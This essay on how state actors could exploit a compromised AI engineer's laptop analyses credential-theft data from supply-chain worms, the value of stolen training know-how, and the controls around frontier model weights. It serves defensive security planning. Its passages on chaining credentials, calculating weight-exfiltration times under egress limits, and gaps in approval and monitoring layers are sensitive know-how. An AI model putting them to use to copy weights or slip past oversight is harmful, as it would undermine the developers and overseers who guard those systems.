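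GitGuardian (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 developer systems in the Nx attack. About half still worked when GitGuardian checked, an average of roughly one per machine.

The November worm exposed much more data, but a smaller share of the credentials worked. GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of the public repositories and found 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 still worked. The company later put the number of compromised machines at 6,943, which works out to about one working secret for every two machines.

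GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, in the same attack, 44 per cent of the machines held more than ten secrets and 405 held over 100. These figures must count some secrets more than once, because 405 machines with over 100 secrets each would hold more than 40,000, and the whole collection has only 33,185 different ones.

However, the number of working secrets is a minimum. Some owners had probably cancelled their secrets before GitGuardian tested them, and GitGuardian cannot test passwords or private keys, including SSH keys. A laptop with no confirmed secret in this data could still have held an SSH key to every server its owner used.

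The averages also describe laptops poorly. GitGuardian classed 59 per cent of the machines as build servers. The cloud security company Wiz used different methods in *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) and also found that laptops and desktops were the minority, with 23 per cent of the infections on developers' own machines.

Wiz tracked the stolen credentials for longer than GitGuardian did, and its results show how widely their lifespans vary. The August 2025 figures come from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which covers the Nx attack, and the latest figures come from its *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*.

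| Credentials | Stolen | Checked | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | 26–27 August 2025 | Morning of 28 August | Almost 90% |
| The same tokens | 26–27 August 2025 | Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| The same tokens, after GitHub cancelled them in bulk | 26–27 August 2025 | By the evening of 30 August | About 5% |
| Short-lived JWTs | From 24 November 2025 | 1 December | 25 of roughly 5,000 |
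| npm tokens | From 24 November 2025 | 1 December | Over 60% |
| npm tokens | From 24 November 2025 | 28 December | Under 10% |
| Cloud credentials | From 24 November 2025 | 28 December | About 50% |

Almost all the JWTs had expired on their own within a week. The total of 5,000 is estimated from Wiz's rounded percentages, but even if it were off by half, about 99 per cent of the tokens would have been useless by 1 December.

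Owners were slow to cancel the other stolen credentials. Between the morning of 28 August and the following evening, the share of GitHub tokens that still worked fell by only about ten percentage points. GitHub then intervened and cut it to 5 per cent. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data it had found, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected. At the end of December, a month after one of the year's most heavily publicised attacks, hundreds of long-lived cloud keys and more than 200 keys for OpenAI and Gemini still worked.

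GitHub could cancel the tokens in bulk because the attackers had posted them publicly. An intelligence service that copied a token from one engineer's laptop would keep it secret, so the provider wouldn't know which token to cancel. The slow decline over the first few days is therefore a better guide to a quiet theft than the sudden drop on the third or fourth day. A quietly stolen token may last even longer than that slow decline suggests, because the owners in this attack could have read about it in the news.

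### How does one credential lead to others?

A credential stolen from a laptop is often less useful than the credentials it leads to. it-daily's *Shai-Hulud Worm Scans 469 Locations for Credentials* describes the usual sequence, in which an access token on a developer's machine opens source code that contains cloud credentials.

In the Nx attack, stolen GitHub tokens exposed about ten times as many working secrets as the initial thefts. Those thefts yielded a little over 1,100 working secrets. About a day later, on 28 August 2025, the attackers used the tokens to make their victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, which contained 82,901 more secrets, of which 11,168 worked.

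That ratio is rough. Wiz counted only about 6,700 repositories, from at least 480 accounts, and more than 700 of the repositories belonged to one organisation. The secrets were also concentrated, since GitGuardian found them in just 2,399 repositories. Someone who stole one engineer's token might find nothing further or hundreds of keys, depending on how well her employer kept secrets out of its code.

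GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones. Developers are often less careful with code that they expect only colleagues to see. About 28 per cent of the incidents GitGuardian recorded happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords into messages when a colleague needs them urgently. An intruder who can read an engineer's work chat can search it for secrets too.

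According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65 per cent had leaked working secrets on GitHub. Wiz said some of the leaks could have exposed training data or private models. The leaks were public, so anyone could have found them without access to an engineer's laptop, and "AI company" covers many firms far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

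Over-broad permissions have a similar effect even where the code is clean. The November worm stole a GitHub token with administrator rights over the whole GitHub organisation of Trust Wallet, a maker of cryptocurrency software. It also stole the credentials Trust Wallet used to publish its browser extension. A month later, customers lost $7 million through a malicious version of that extension. After Wiz noticed the connection, Trust Wallet said it had "high confidence" that the two incidents were likely related. The attackers could have reached the extension with either credential, but not with a token limited to reading one project.

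Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that each token specify which service it is for and what its holder may do there, so that a stolen token won't work anywhere else. In practice, engineers tend to request more permissions than a task needs, because having too few would stop their work and the extra ones cause no trouble until someone steals the token.

### Why are coding agents' tokens a special case?

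To fix a bug, a coding agent has to read the repository, run tests and perhaps check an error report in another system, so it needs its own credentials. Many agents connect to other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) lists repositories, cloud accounts, build systems, package registries and chat tools among what a typical agent can reach during a working session. Engineers once used separate credentials for each of these at different times, but with an agent, the credentials tend to be live on one machine at the same time.

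Developers also store keys carelessly. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files published on GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames setup guides, because many popular ones recommend putting the key directly in the file.

Attackers now look for credentials in AI agents' files. GitGuardian (2026) compared a worm from August 2026 with the earlier version, whose code criminals had released in May. The newer worm searched 469 places for credentials, up from 189, and the additions included files belonging to Cursor, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and several other agents. Such tools were already common on programmers' machines a year earlier. In the Nx attack, GitGuardian found at least one on 33 per cent of the affected systems, and Wiz, using its own sample, found at least one on roughly half.

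SOCRadar, which sells monitoring of stolen data, reports a much larger number, over 3.1 million stolen credential records for OpenAI alone in 2025. Most appear to be logins of ordinary ChatGPT users, and SOCRadar did not establish how many still worked. More than 98 per cent of the infected computers in its data ran Windows, whereas 85 per cent of the systems in GitGuardian's Nx data were Macs. The two datasets probably cover quite different groups of people, and engineers at AI developers are likely to be more like those in GitGuardian's.

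SOCRadar notes that engineers often use the same agent, sometimes with the same account, at work and on their own computers. If an engineer once connected her personal copy to the company's repositories and forgot about it, someone who stole her personal laptop could reach the company's code through a device the employer had never seen.

### What difference does a week make?

An example with invented figures shows how lifetime and revocation together limit how long a stolen credential works. An attacker copies three newly issued credentials at the same moment. One lasts 12 hours, one lasts 30 days and one never expires. The attacker first tries them 48 hours after the theft, and the company revokes all three at 168 hours (7 days).

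The time he can use each one is:

usable time = (expiry or revocation, whichever comes first) − first use

A negative result means the credential had stopped working before he tried it. The 12-hour credential had expired 36 hours earlier. The other two are revoked before they expire, so each gives him 168 − 48 = 120 hours, or five days.

| First use | Company cancels | 12-hour credential | 30-day credential | Credential with no expiry |
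|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 48 hours | Day 7 | Nothing | 5 days | 5 days |
| After 48 hours | Day 3 | Nothing | 1 day | 1 day |
| After 48 hours | After 24 hours | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| After 48 hours | Never | Nothing | 28 days | No limit |
| After 1 hour | Day 7 | 11 hours | 6 days 23 hours | 6 days 23 hours |
| After 1 hour | After 24 hours | 11 hours | 23 hours | 23 hours |

Earlier reporting greatly shortens the time the slow attacker can use the stolen credentials. If the engineer calls the security team from the airport instead of waiting until she is home, and the company cancels her credentials on day 3 instead of day 7, his usable time falls by 80 per cent. If the company cancels them within a day, he has no usable time.

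The 30-day credential is no safer than the permanent one as long as the company cancels both. The expiry date matters when the company overlooks a credential, as Grafana overlooked one key in May 2026. If the thief were equally likely to take the credential at any point in its 30 days, and the company revoked it on day 7, his average usable time would fall only slightly, from five days to 4.25.

The 48-hour delay is the weakest assumption. It is close to the delay at Grafana, where intruders first used the overlooked key on the third day, and the Nx attackers took about a day. But a prepared attacker can begin at once, and GitGuardian warns that once automated malware is running, people can't react fast enough to stop it. If the attacker starts within the hour, fast reporting still helps a great deal with the longer-lived credentials. The 12-hour credential gives the attacker 11 hours of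 access with or without fast reporting, and only a shorter lifetime would reduce that.

Taking a week to respond is not unusually slow. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* reports that valuable cloud and build-system credentials stolen by the November worm still worked more than 72 hours after the worm became public. An employer has much less information when an engineer only suspects that someone handled her laptop than when an attack is publicly known.

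An intruder may copy the most important repositories in the first few hours and learn little in the following days, so cutting the time a stolen credential works from five days to one could prevent much less than 80 per cent of the loss. The intruder can also use that time to create new credentials, as the CircleCI intruder was able to do, and these keep working after the company cancels the stolen one. The security team therefore has to look for anything the account created while the intruder had access to it.

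These time limits don't protect the company while the laptop is still compromised, because the intruder receives each new credential as the engineer does. SOCRadar advises companies to isolate and clean the device before replacing any credentials. If nobody does, an infection can last for weeks. A month after the November worm's attack began, it was still producing between 100 and 200 new public repositories of stolen data a day. Wiz traced over 90 per cent of these later cases to one malicious add-on for code editors. The add-on's distributor had withdrawn it on 26 November, but copies stayed on developers' machines until its makers published a clean version on 24 December that replaced them automatically.

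## What are source code and research notes worth to a state?

A stolen credential is worth only as much as the files it opens. At a frontier AI developer, many of those files are source code and research notes, which have no published market price. In May 2026, criminals offered to sell what they claimed was Mistral's internal code for $25,000. But a state that builds its own models would value such code by the time and computing power it saves, which could be worth far more.

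### Owning a model or knowing how to build one

A thief who has a frontier model's weights can use the model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that he can run it and adapt it to his own purposes without doing any research. But he has only that one model, which will fall behind as the developer releases better ones.

A state that steals algorithmic insights, such as a more efficient training method, can use them in every model it builds from then on, although they don't give it a model to run immediately. RAND therefore considers some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model.

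RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A state that had stolen the technique before researchers described it publicly would not have gained a finished model, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

The amount of hardware a thief needs depends on the kind of insight stolen. A better way to train a model from scratch is useful mainly to someone with a very large number of chips. Techniques for improving a model after its main training, or for running it more cheaply, need much less hardware. RAND warns that small teams could apply these techniques to models that anyone can download, so a state with no large AI industry might also want them.

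How much all of this is worth to a state depends on whether it can use what it steals. A thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to follow a training recipe. RAND adds that a thief without them could still sell the recipe, pass it to a better-equipped ally or use it to fix a particular weakness.

### What makes an insight easy to steal or worth stealing?

RAND describes six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how exposed it is, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief gains from it. The table gives illustrative entries for two examples that RAND mentions, a small tuning trick and a complete training pipeline (all the programs that turn raw data into a finished model).

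| Property | What it means | A tuning trick | A complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information a thief has to take | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | How many employees need it for their work | Perhaps one small team | Many engineers |
| Medium | Where it exists | Notes, chat messages, people's memories | Code repositories, settings, documentation |
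| Observability | Whether outsiders can detect it from the finished model | Often not | In part |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models and chips | Often | Only after a lot of adaptation |
| Shelf life | How long it stays useful and unknown to others | Weeks to years | Parts of it go out of date as the company changes it |

Small insights are the hardest to protect because someone can remember one and repeat it in conversation. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is simple enough in concept that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

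A compromised laptop matters more for insights that are too large for anyone to memorize, such as a training pipeline. An intruder with an engineer's access to the code can copy the whole pipeline, then use the notes and chat on the same account to learn how the parts fit together.

The same insight, such as a training recipe, can also exist in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. Locking down the code repository does little good if an engineer has pasted the important settings into a chat channel.

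### How much could one engineer reach at OpenAI?

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (4 November 2026) is the fullest public account of access inside a frontier developer. It relies on the same five unnamed people as the other press accounts of OpenAI's shared code repository. It adds that anybody with access to the code could open sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, and that GitHub and Slack once held much of the company's research documentation.

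Those five people described a long-running argument inside the company. Some employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff complained to top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about their concerns.

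AsiaOne describes the repository as dense and complicated. Its size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. An intelligence service that copied the repository would no longer need a large team of specialists to spend months finding the important parts. It could run the search on its own computers, so OpenAI would have no logs of what the agents looked for.

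OpenAI said that its shared repository leaves out critical details of its models as well as the weights, so its reply about separate, restricted repositories also applies to know-how. One of the five people agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

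Both accounts could be true. A typical engineer may be able to read most of the code while the most valuable methods are in repositories she cannot open. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the value is in the code she can read, and that share matters more than the number of lines.

### What did Linwei Ding take from Google?

The trial of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, gives firmer evidence of how much one engineer can take. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

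The pages described the hardware and software that train and run large AI models: Google's custom chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a network card Google designed for its data centres. Ding took know-how about building and running AI supercomputers, and the public accounts do not mention recipes for training particular models.

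While still at Google, Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document from his indictment that describes Google's system and says "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that the scheme failed after Google learned that Ding had promoted his company at a large technology conference in China. An intelligence service that had copied the same pages would not have needed to attract investors, so it would have had no reason to expose itself this way.

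Much of what he took may have had little value. Prosecutors said he transferred more than 14,000 files, but the trade-secret charges concerned 105 documents. If each document was one file, less than 1% of the files were alleged trade secrets. The defence said one of the documents marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon.

Prosecutors argued that the 105 documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" and undercut a decade of Google's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers replied that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

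In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but left the trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The Justice Department is appealing.

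Ding's sentence is little help in valuing the documents. His lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria gave him a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Restitution compensates the victim, and Google still had its technology, so that sum does not measure what the documents could have saved a rival.

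The US government has since treated the theft as more serious than the sentence might suggest. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies in October 2026. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry rejected the sanctions. MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that was also sanctioned, denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

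The case shows that someone with one engineer's access can take thousands of pages over a year without the employer noticing, but not that any state received them or that anyone used them to build a working supercomputer.

### A few lines of code for $100 million

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets and thought they might be succeeding.

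The number is plausible, although he gave no example or calculation and had a reason to choose a striking figure, since he was asking the US government to help protect companies like his. If a company spends $1 billion on training and a short change to the code makes training 10 per cent more efficient, it gets a result that would otherwise have cost $1.1 billion, so the change is worth $100 million. On a $10 billion training budget, a 1 per cent improvement would be worth the same.

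A 10 per cent saving is worth $100 million to a company about to spend $1 billion, but only about $100,000 to a university laboratory with a $1 million budget.

### Turning months of know-how into money

A broader estimate can start from how fast the whole field improves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a developer gets about as much from one chip with this year's methods as from three with last year's.

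Suppose that a frontier developer's methods are six months ahead of a state's, and that the state steals all of them. The gain in computing power is:

gain = (yearly rate of progress) ^ (months of know-how ÷ 12)

At a threefold yearly rate, six months of progress is a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.73. The state can spend $1 billion on training and get a model that would have cost it $1.73 billion with its old methods, so the stolen know-how saves it about $730 million. If it wanted only the $1 billion model it was already planning, it could build it for about $580 million and save $420 million. The larger figure is the better guide for a state racing to build the strongest model it can afford.

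The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. The research behind the threefold figure ends in 2023, and Amodei said in his 2025 talk that costs were falling about fourfold a year. The table also includes an assumed sixfold rate as a high case.

| Know-how gained | Saved at threefold progress | Saved at fourfold progress | Saved at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $730 million (1.73 times the compute) | $1 billion (2 times) | $1.45 billion (2.45 times) |
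| 3 months | $320 million | $410 million | $570 million |
| 1 month | $96 million | $120 million | $160 million |

All the savings assume a training budget of $1 billion and scale with it. A state that can spend only $100 million on training would save $73 million from six months of know-how at the threefold rate.

If export controls stop a state from buying as many advanced chips as it wants, money is an imperfect measure of what better methods are worth to it. Those methods may be its only quick way to get the effect of 73 per cent more chips. The state might value them well above the dollar figure, even though its small stock of chips lowers that figure.

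### How much of that would a thief really get?

No single account is likely to give a state all six months. The engineer can open only some of the repositories, and her colleagues haven't written down everything they know. The state's engineers will also fail to get some of the methods working on different chips and data.

Each of these problems reduces the number of months gained. Suppose that the account reaches half of the relevant know-how, that two-thirds of that exists in writing, and that the state's engineers can use half of what they read. Then:

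½ × ⅔ × ½ = ⅙

One-sixth of six months is one month, worth about $96 million at the threefold rate. That is close to Amodei's figure for a single secret, but only by coincidence, because all three fractions are invented.

Because the fractions are multiplied together, small changes in them make a large difference to the result. If each were 80 per cent, the state would gain about three months and save $325 million. If each were 30 per cent, it would gain about five days and save $15 million. The evidence is too limited to rule out either result.

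OpenAI's reply about separate repositories is a reason to lower the first fraction for an ordinary engineer, though perhaps not for a senior researcher who can open them. The Ding case is relevant to the last fraction because documents about Google's custom chips are most useful to someone who can have similar chips made. RAND lists whether an insight works on other hardware as one factor in its value.

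The calculation also treats the value of stolen know-how as proportional to the amount stolen. Half of a training recipe may be useless without the other half, or it may contain the one change that produces most of the gain. The average result for many thefts could therefore poorly predict the result of any one theft.

### Would the state have learned it anyway?

Much of what a frontier developer knows does not stay secret for long. Rivals discover the same methods, researchers change jobs, and companies publish papers and patents. Google researchers published the transformer architecture. In the Ding case, the defence argued that much of the technology was already in Google's public patents.

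Stealing an idea saves a state time only if it can use the idea before it would have learned it another way. If its engineers need three months to adapt a stolen method and a rival publishes the method after two, the state has gained nothing. RAND writes that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might for years.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit the value further. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. If a state could match the open models without stealing anything, a complete theft would move it forward by four months rather than six. At the threefold rate, the saving falls from $730 million to $440 million. If an incomplete theft again gains one-sixth as much time as a complete one, its saving falls from $96 million to about $63 million.

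DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, strengthens this objection. Amodei said in 2025 that it was the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A state with companies like that has less to gain from stealing, because its own engineers would find many of the methods.

However, the four-month lag probably understates the gap in know-how. It measures the gap between released models, but a developer's repositories may contain methods for models it will not release for months. If those methods are three months ahead of its best released model, the real gap is closer to seven months than four.

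An open model can also perform well without its makers knowing how the best closed model works. They can, for example, train it on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation that RAND lists among those that helped DeepSeek. Distillation can pass on much of the stronger model's ability, but it doesn't reveal the experiments and training methods that produced that ability, and a developer that relies on it still needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

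Even if every method in a stolen repository had already appeared in a paper, the thief would learn which ones the frontier developer decided to keep. That would help because researchers publish far more ideas than any company can test at full scale, and many fail at that scale.

So the objection is strong for stolen methods that the developer has already used in a released model, but much weaker for its current research.

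### Is the code any use without the company around it?

Ding's lawyers compared the documents he took to a single piece of a complex puzzle. They argued that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into infrastructure, and that knowing how Google did things was worth little by itself. RAND partly agrees, since it treats the value of an insight as dependent on the thief's chips, data and engineers.

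The argument is strong for a start-up with a few employees and no data centre, but weaker for a large state that already has data centres and companies training their own models. Such a state has most of what it needs, so source code and research notes that supply what it lacks are worth more to it than to the start-up.

The code is also hard for outsiders to use, because engineers write it for their own company's chips, data and internal tools, and often don't explain their choices. An outsider may see that the developer changed a setting halfway through training without knowing whether the change was essential, a fix for a fault in one data centre or a mistake. Copying everything could reproduce the mistakes along with the improvements.

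AI agents reduce this difficulty, since they can trace how one part of the code depends on another, but they cannot recover a reason that isn't in the files. The thief needs the experimental history for that, which is why research notes and chat messages can add so much to a stolen repository.

That history can cost far more than training the final model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model. RAND repeats the figure but warns that it excludes the company's earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see the effect. Analysts cited by RAND put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the company can use the same hardware for many projects, but they show that the cost of the final run reflects little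 of the total effort. Amodei similarly said that DeepSeek and Anthropic had each spent billions on research and development around their models.

A large part of that money goes to failed experiments. Suppose a developer tests 40 ideas at $5 million each and keeps four. The code includes the four that worked but may contain no trace of the other 36, which cost $180 million. A thief who has only the code and wants to improve on it will think of many of the same ideas. If he repeats half of the failures, he wastes $90 million that he could have saved by reading the notes.

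These savings partly overlap with the earlier estimate, because avoiding failed experiments is one way a state saves months. Adding the $90 million to the $96 million would therefore count some of the same progress twice.

A record of failures can also mislead. An idea that didn't work on a small model may work on a large one, and an experiment may fail because of a programming error. A state that trusted the notes completely could abandon a useful idea. Still, its researchers would usually be better off knowing about the failure, since they could check how the developer ran the test and decide whether to repeat it.

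Some of the history was never written down, and a state can try to hire the people who remember it. According to AsiaOne, a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with the OpenAI engineer arrested over the recording device and had tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. Stolen research notes would make this recruitment easier, because they often name the person who ran each experiment.

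## Can an attacker get from an engineer's laptop to the model weights?

Code and research notes often end up on laptops, but hardly anyone needs a frontier model's weights there. An engineer who wants to use the model sends it text over the network and reads the reply, and a researcher who wants to change it can usually send instructions to the servers where it runs. An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop may still be able to use her permissions on those servers.

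### Why weights differ from code and notes

RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. One terabyte would fill the disk of many laptops. An intruder can copy a valuable training trick in a second, but copying the weights takes either a long time or a very fast connection, and either may attract attention.

Many engineers and researchers need to know a model's architecture, which is its overall structure, but few need to read the weights, which are the numbers it has learned. A company can therefore keep the weights in a few places and control who has access to them, which it can't do with know-how.

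The weights are also a more valuable target. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to have a model write about 750 words. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Google DeepMind (2025) says that anyone with access to the weights can also remove most of a model's safeguards.

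A company has to use its model weights, so it cannot simply lock them away. An older OpenAI post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, explains that researchers can train new models only if the company puts weights on its research systems, which makes the credentials for those systems a target. An engineer's laptop may hold some of those credentials.

### What the server-only rule removes and what it leaves

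RAND's rule that weights stay on servers starts at WSL2, where the company also encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption keys in a separate management system. At WSL1, the company stores its weights mainly in the cloud, but stray copies may exist elsewhere.

The WSL2 rule prevents the simplest theft. A border officer or hotel intruder who copies the laptop's disk gets no frontier weights, even if he keeps the laptop indefinitely and can decrypt the disk.

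Small models are a partial exception, because RAND wrote its levels for large trained models. A researcher might keep an experimental model with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers) on her laptop. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 8 gigabytes. It would be worth far less than a frontier model, though an attacker might learn something from it about the company's methods.

The rule does not stop an attacker from misusing an engineer's access to the servers. At WSL2, the whole development team that works on a model may have access to its weights, including remotely through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into the company's network. RAND does require engineers to use a physical security key for every sensitive action, or at least to use it again after a short period such as 60 seconds. This makes a copied session token much less useful here than it is for email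 or chat.

An intruder who stays on the laptop while the engineer works is harder to stop, because he looks like an insider and RAND's WSL2 does not cover insider threats. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

WSL2 also allows several copies of the weights on internal servers, including copies the company may not track centrally, as long as each copy meets the rules. A thief needs only one badly protected copy, however secure the others are. At WSL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies.

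### What stands between a session and a copy?

The first barrier is permission. An intruder on an ordinary engineer's laptop can't reach the weights if the engineer's account can't open them. For WSL3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and at most 100 should be able to run their own code on them in an environment that limits what comes out. Nobody keeps this access permanently. Many companies handle such cases with just-in-time access, which grants a privilege for one task and a short period, then removes it automatically.

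If a developer had 3,000 employees (an invented figure), a randomly infected laptop would have a 0.7 per cent chance of belonging to one of the 20 people on the access list. A short list gives less protection against a state that seeks out one of those people, as the LastPass case showed. The protection also depends on the company keeping the list short and removing people who no longer need access.

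Requiring a second person's approval protects against a single hijacked account. The engineer asks for access and gives a reason, and a colleague decides whether to grant it. At WSL3, at least two people must also approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve making a full copy of the weights.

Requiring a colleague's approval works only if she understands the request, has time to check it, is willing to refuse and is using an uncompromised device. Bybit's staff approved a fraudulent transfer because it looked routine, and an approver who sees fifty routine requests a day could easily make the same mistake.

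A restricted interface is a program that lets people use the weights without reading them. RAND describes versions for different kinds of work:

- For ordinary use, the interface accepts text and returns text.
- For further training, it accepts data and corrections from the researcher and returns results, while the weights stay on the server.
- For more flexible research, people run whatever code they like next to the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave.
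- For work that needs full access, people use computers in an isolated room, with no network connection and no devices allowed in or out.

Such an interface stops even an authorised researcher from simply copying the file, so an intruder using her session can't do so either. But the interface has to be designed carefully. RAND warns that code can be unsafe even if it never copies the weights directly, so the security team has to review each interface before anyone uses it.

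An egress limit caps how much data can leave the protected network in a given time. It can slow a thief who has got past every other defense, if it covers every route out.

Monitoring lets the company interrupt a theft. At WSL3, software looks for unusual flows of data and staff check a sample of activity by hand. Monitoring depends on someone responding to the alarms, and LastPass sent alarms to the wrong people. It also depends on records that an intruder can't erase. From WSL2 upwards, RAND requires records that nobody can edit, and at WSL4 it also requires hardware protection for them.

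At WSL4, RAND adds confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data from the rest of the machine even while a program is using it. This could let an engineer manage a server without being able to read the weights on it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet ready for everyday use.

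RAND calls for two independent layers of security at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5. Suppose an intruder has a 20 per cent chance of getting through each layer (again, an invented figure). He would get through two layers once in 25 attempts, four layers once in 625 and eight layers about once in 390,000. Those odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can change the permissions, the interface and the alarms, an attacker who takes over her laptop may be able to defeat several layers at once.

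### How long does it take to move a terabyte?

Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, since a byte is eight bits. The time needed to copy it is:

time = size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

The copy takes about 23 hours at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for an office or home connection, and about 97 days at 1 megabit per second.

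This assumes a steady speed, no interruptions and no other traffic using up the allowance. It also assumes that the thief needs every byte, which may not be true. RAND notes that a model can still work well when each parameter is stored in half a byte, and that part of some models might be dangerous by itself. It therefore advises companies to set their limits as though the model were at most a tenth of its real size.

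| Limit on outgoing data | Whole model (1.05 TB) | A tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 20 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 97 days | 10 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 300 years | 30 years |

The last row uses RAND's example limit for a research server. At that speed, stealing the weights through the limited connection is hardly worth attempting.

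At the speeds in between, a longer transfer helps the defender only if someone is monitoring the traffic. Moving the whole model at 1 megabit per second would take 97 days. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's copying, long enough to move the whole model nearly six times at that speed.

The share of the model that a thief gets before someone stops him is:

share copied = speed × time until someone stops him ÷ size

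If the company took 43 hours to notice, as Grafana did, a thief copying this model at 100 megabits per second would have finished almost 20 hours earlier. A thief limited to 1 megabit per second would have less than 2 per cent of it by then, but would have 84 per cent if the company took 82 days, as LastPass did. A low transfer limit and a quick response are each much less effective alone.

A developer also can't apply a very low limit everywhere, because its public service has to send out answers. If 100,000 customers use a model at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, or about 35 words, the service sends out 160 megabits per second. At that rate, it sends out as much data as the whole model about every 15 hours. A cap on total traffic alone would not protect those servers. The company also needs an interface that lets out only answers, and monitoring that can distinguish answers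 from other data. Research servers are easier to protect with a cap because they send out less data.

Some of the experts who spoke to RAND thought these limits were extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Each group could be right about some systems, because the public service and the research server are so different.

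### What do the developers say they do?

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the most detail. The company introduced the protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it lists compromised employee devices among six main ways an attack could unfold. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, explain why they need it and get a second person's approval. Access expires automatically.

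Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary and didn't say what they were. It expects eventually to make them low enough that an attacker would struggle to steal the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's network. To set the limits, it has already had to work out where its data normally goes, which makes unusual traffic easier to spot.

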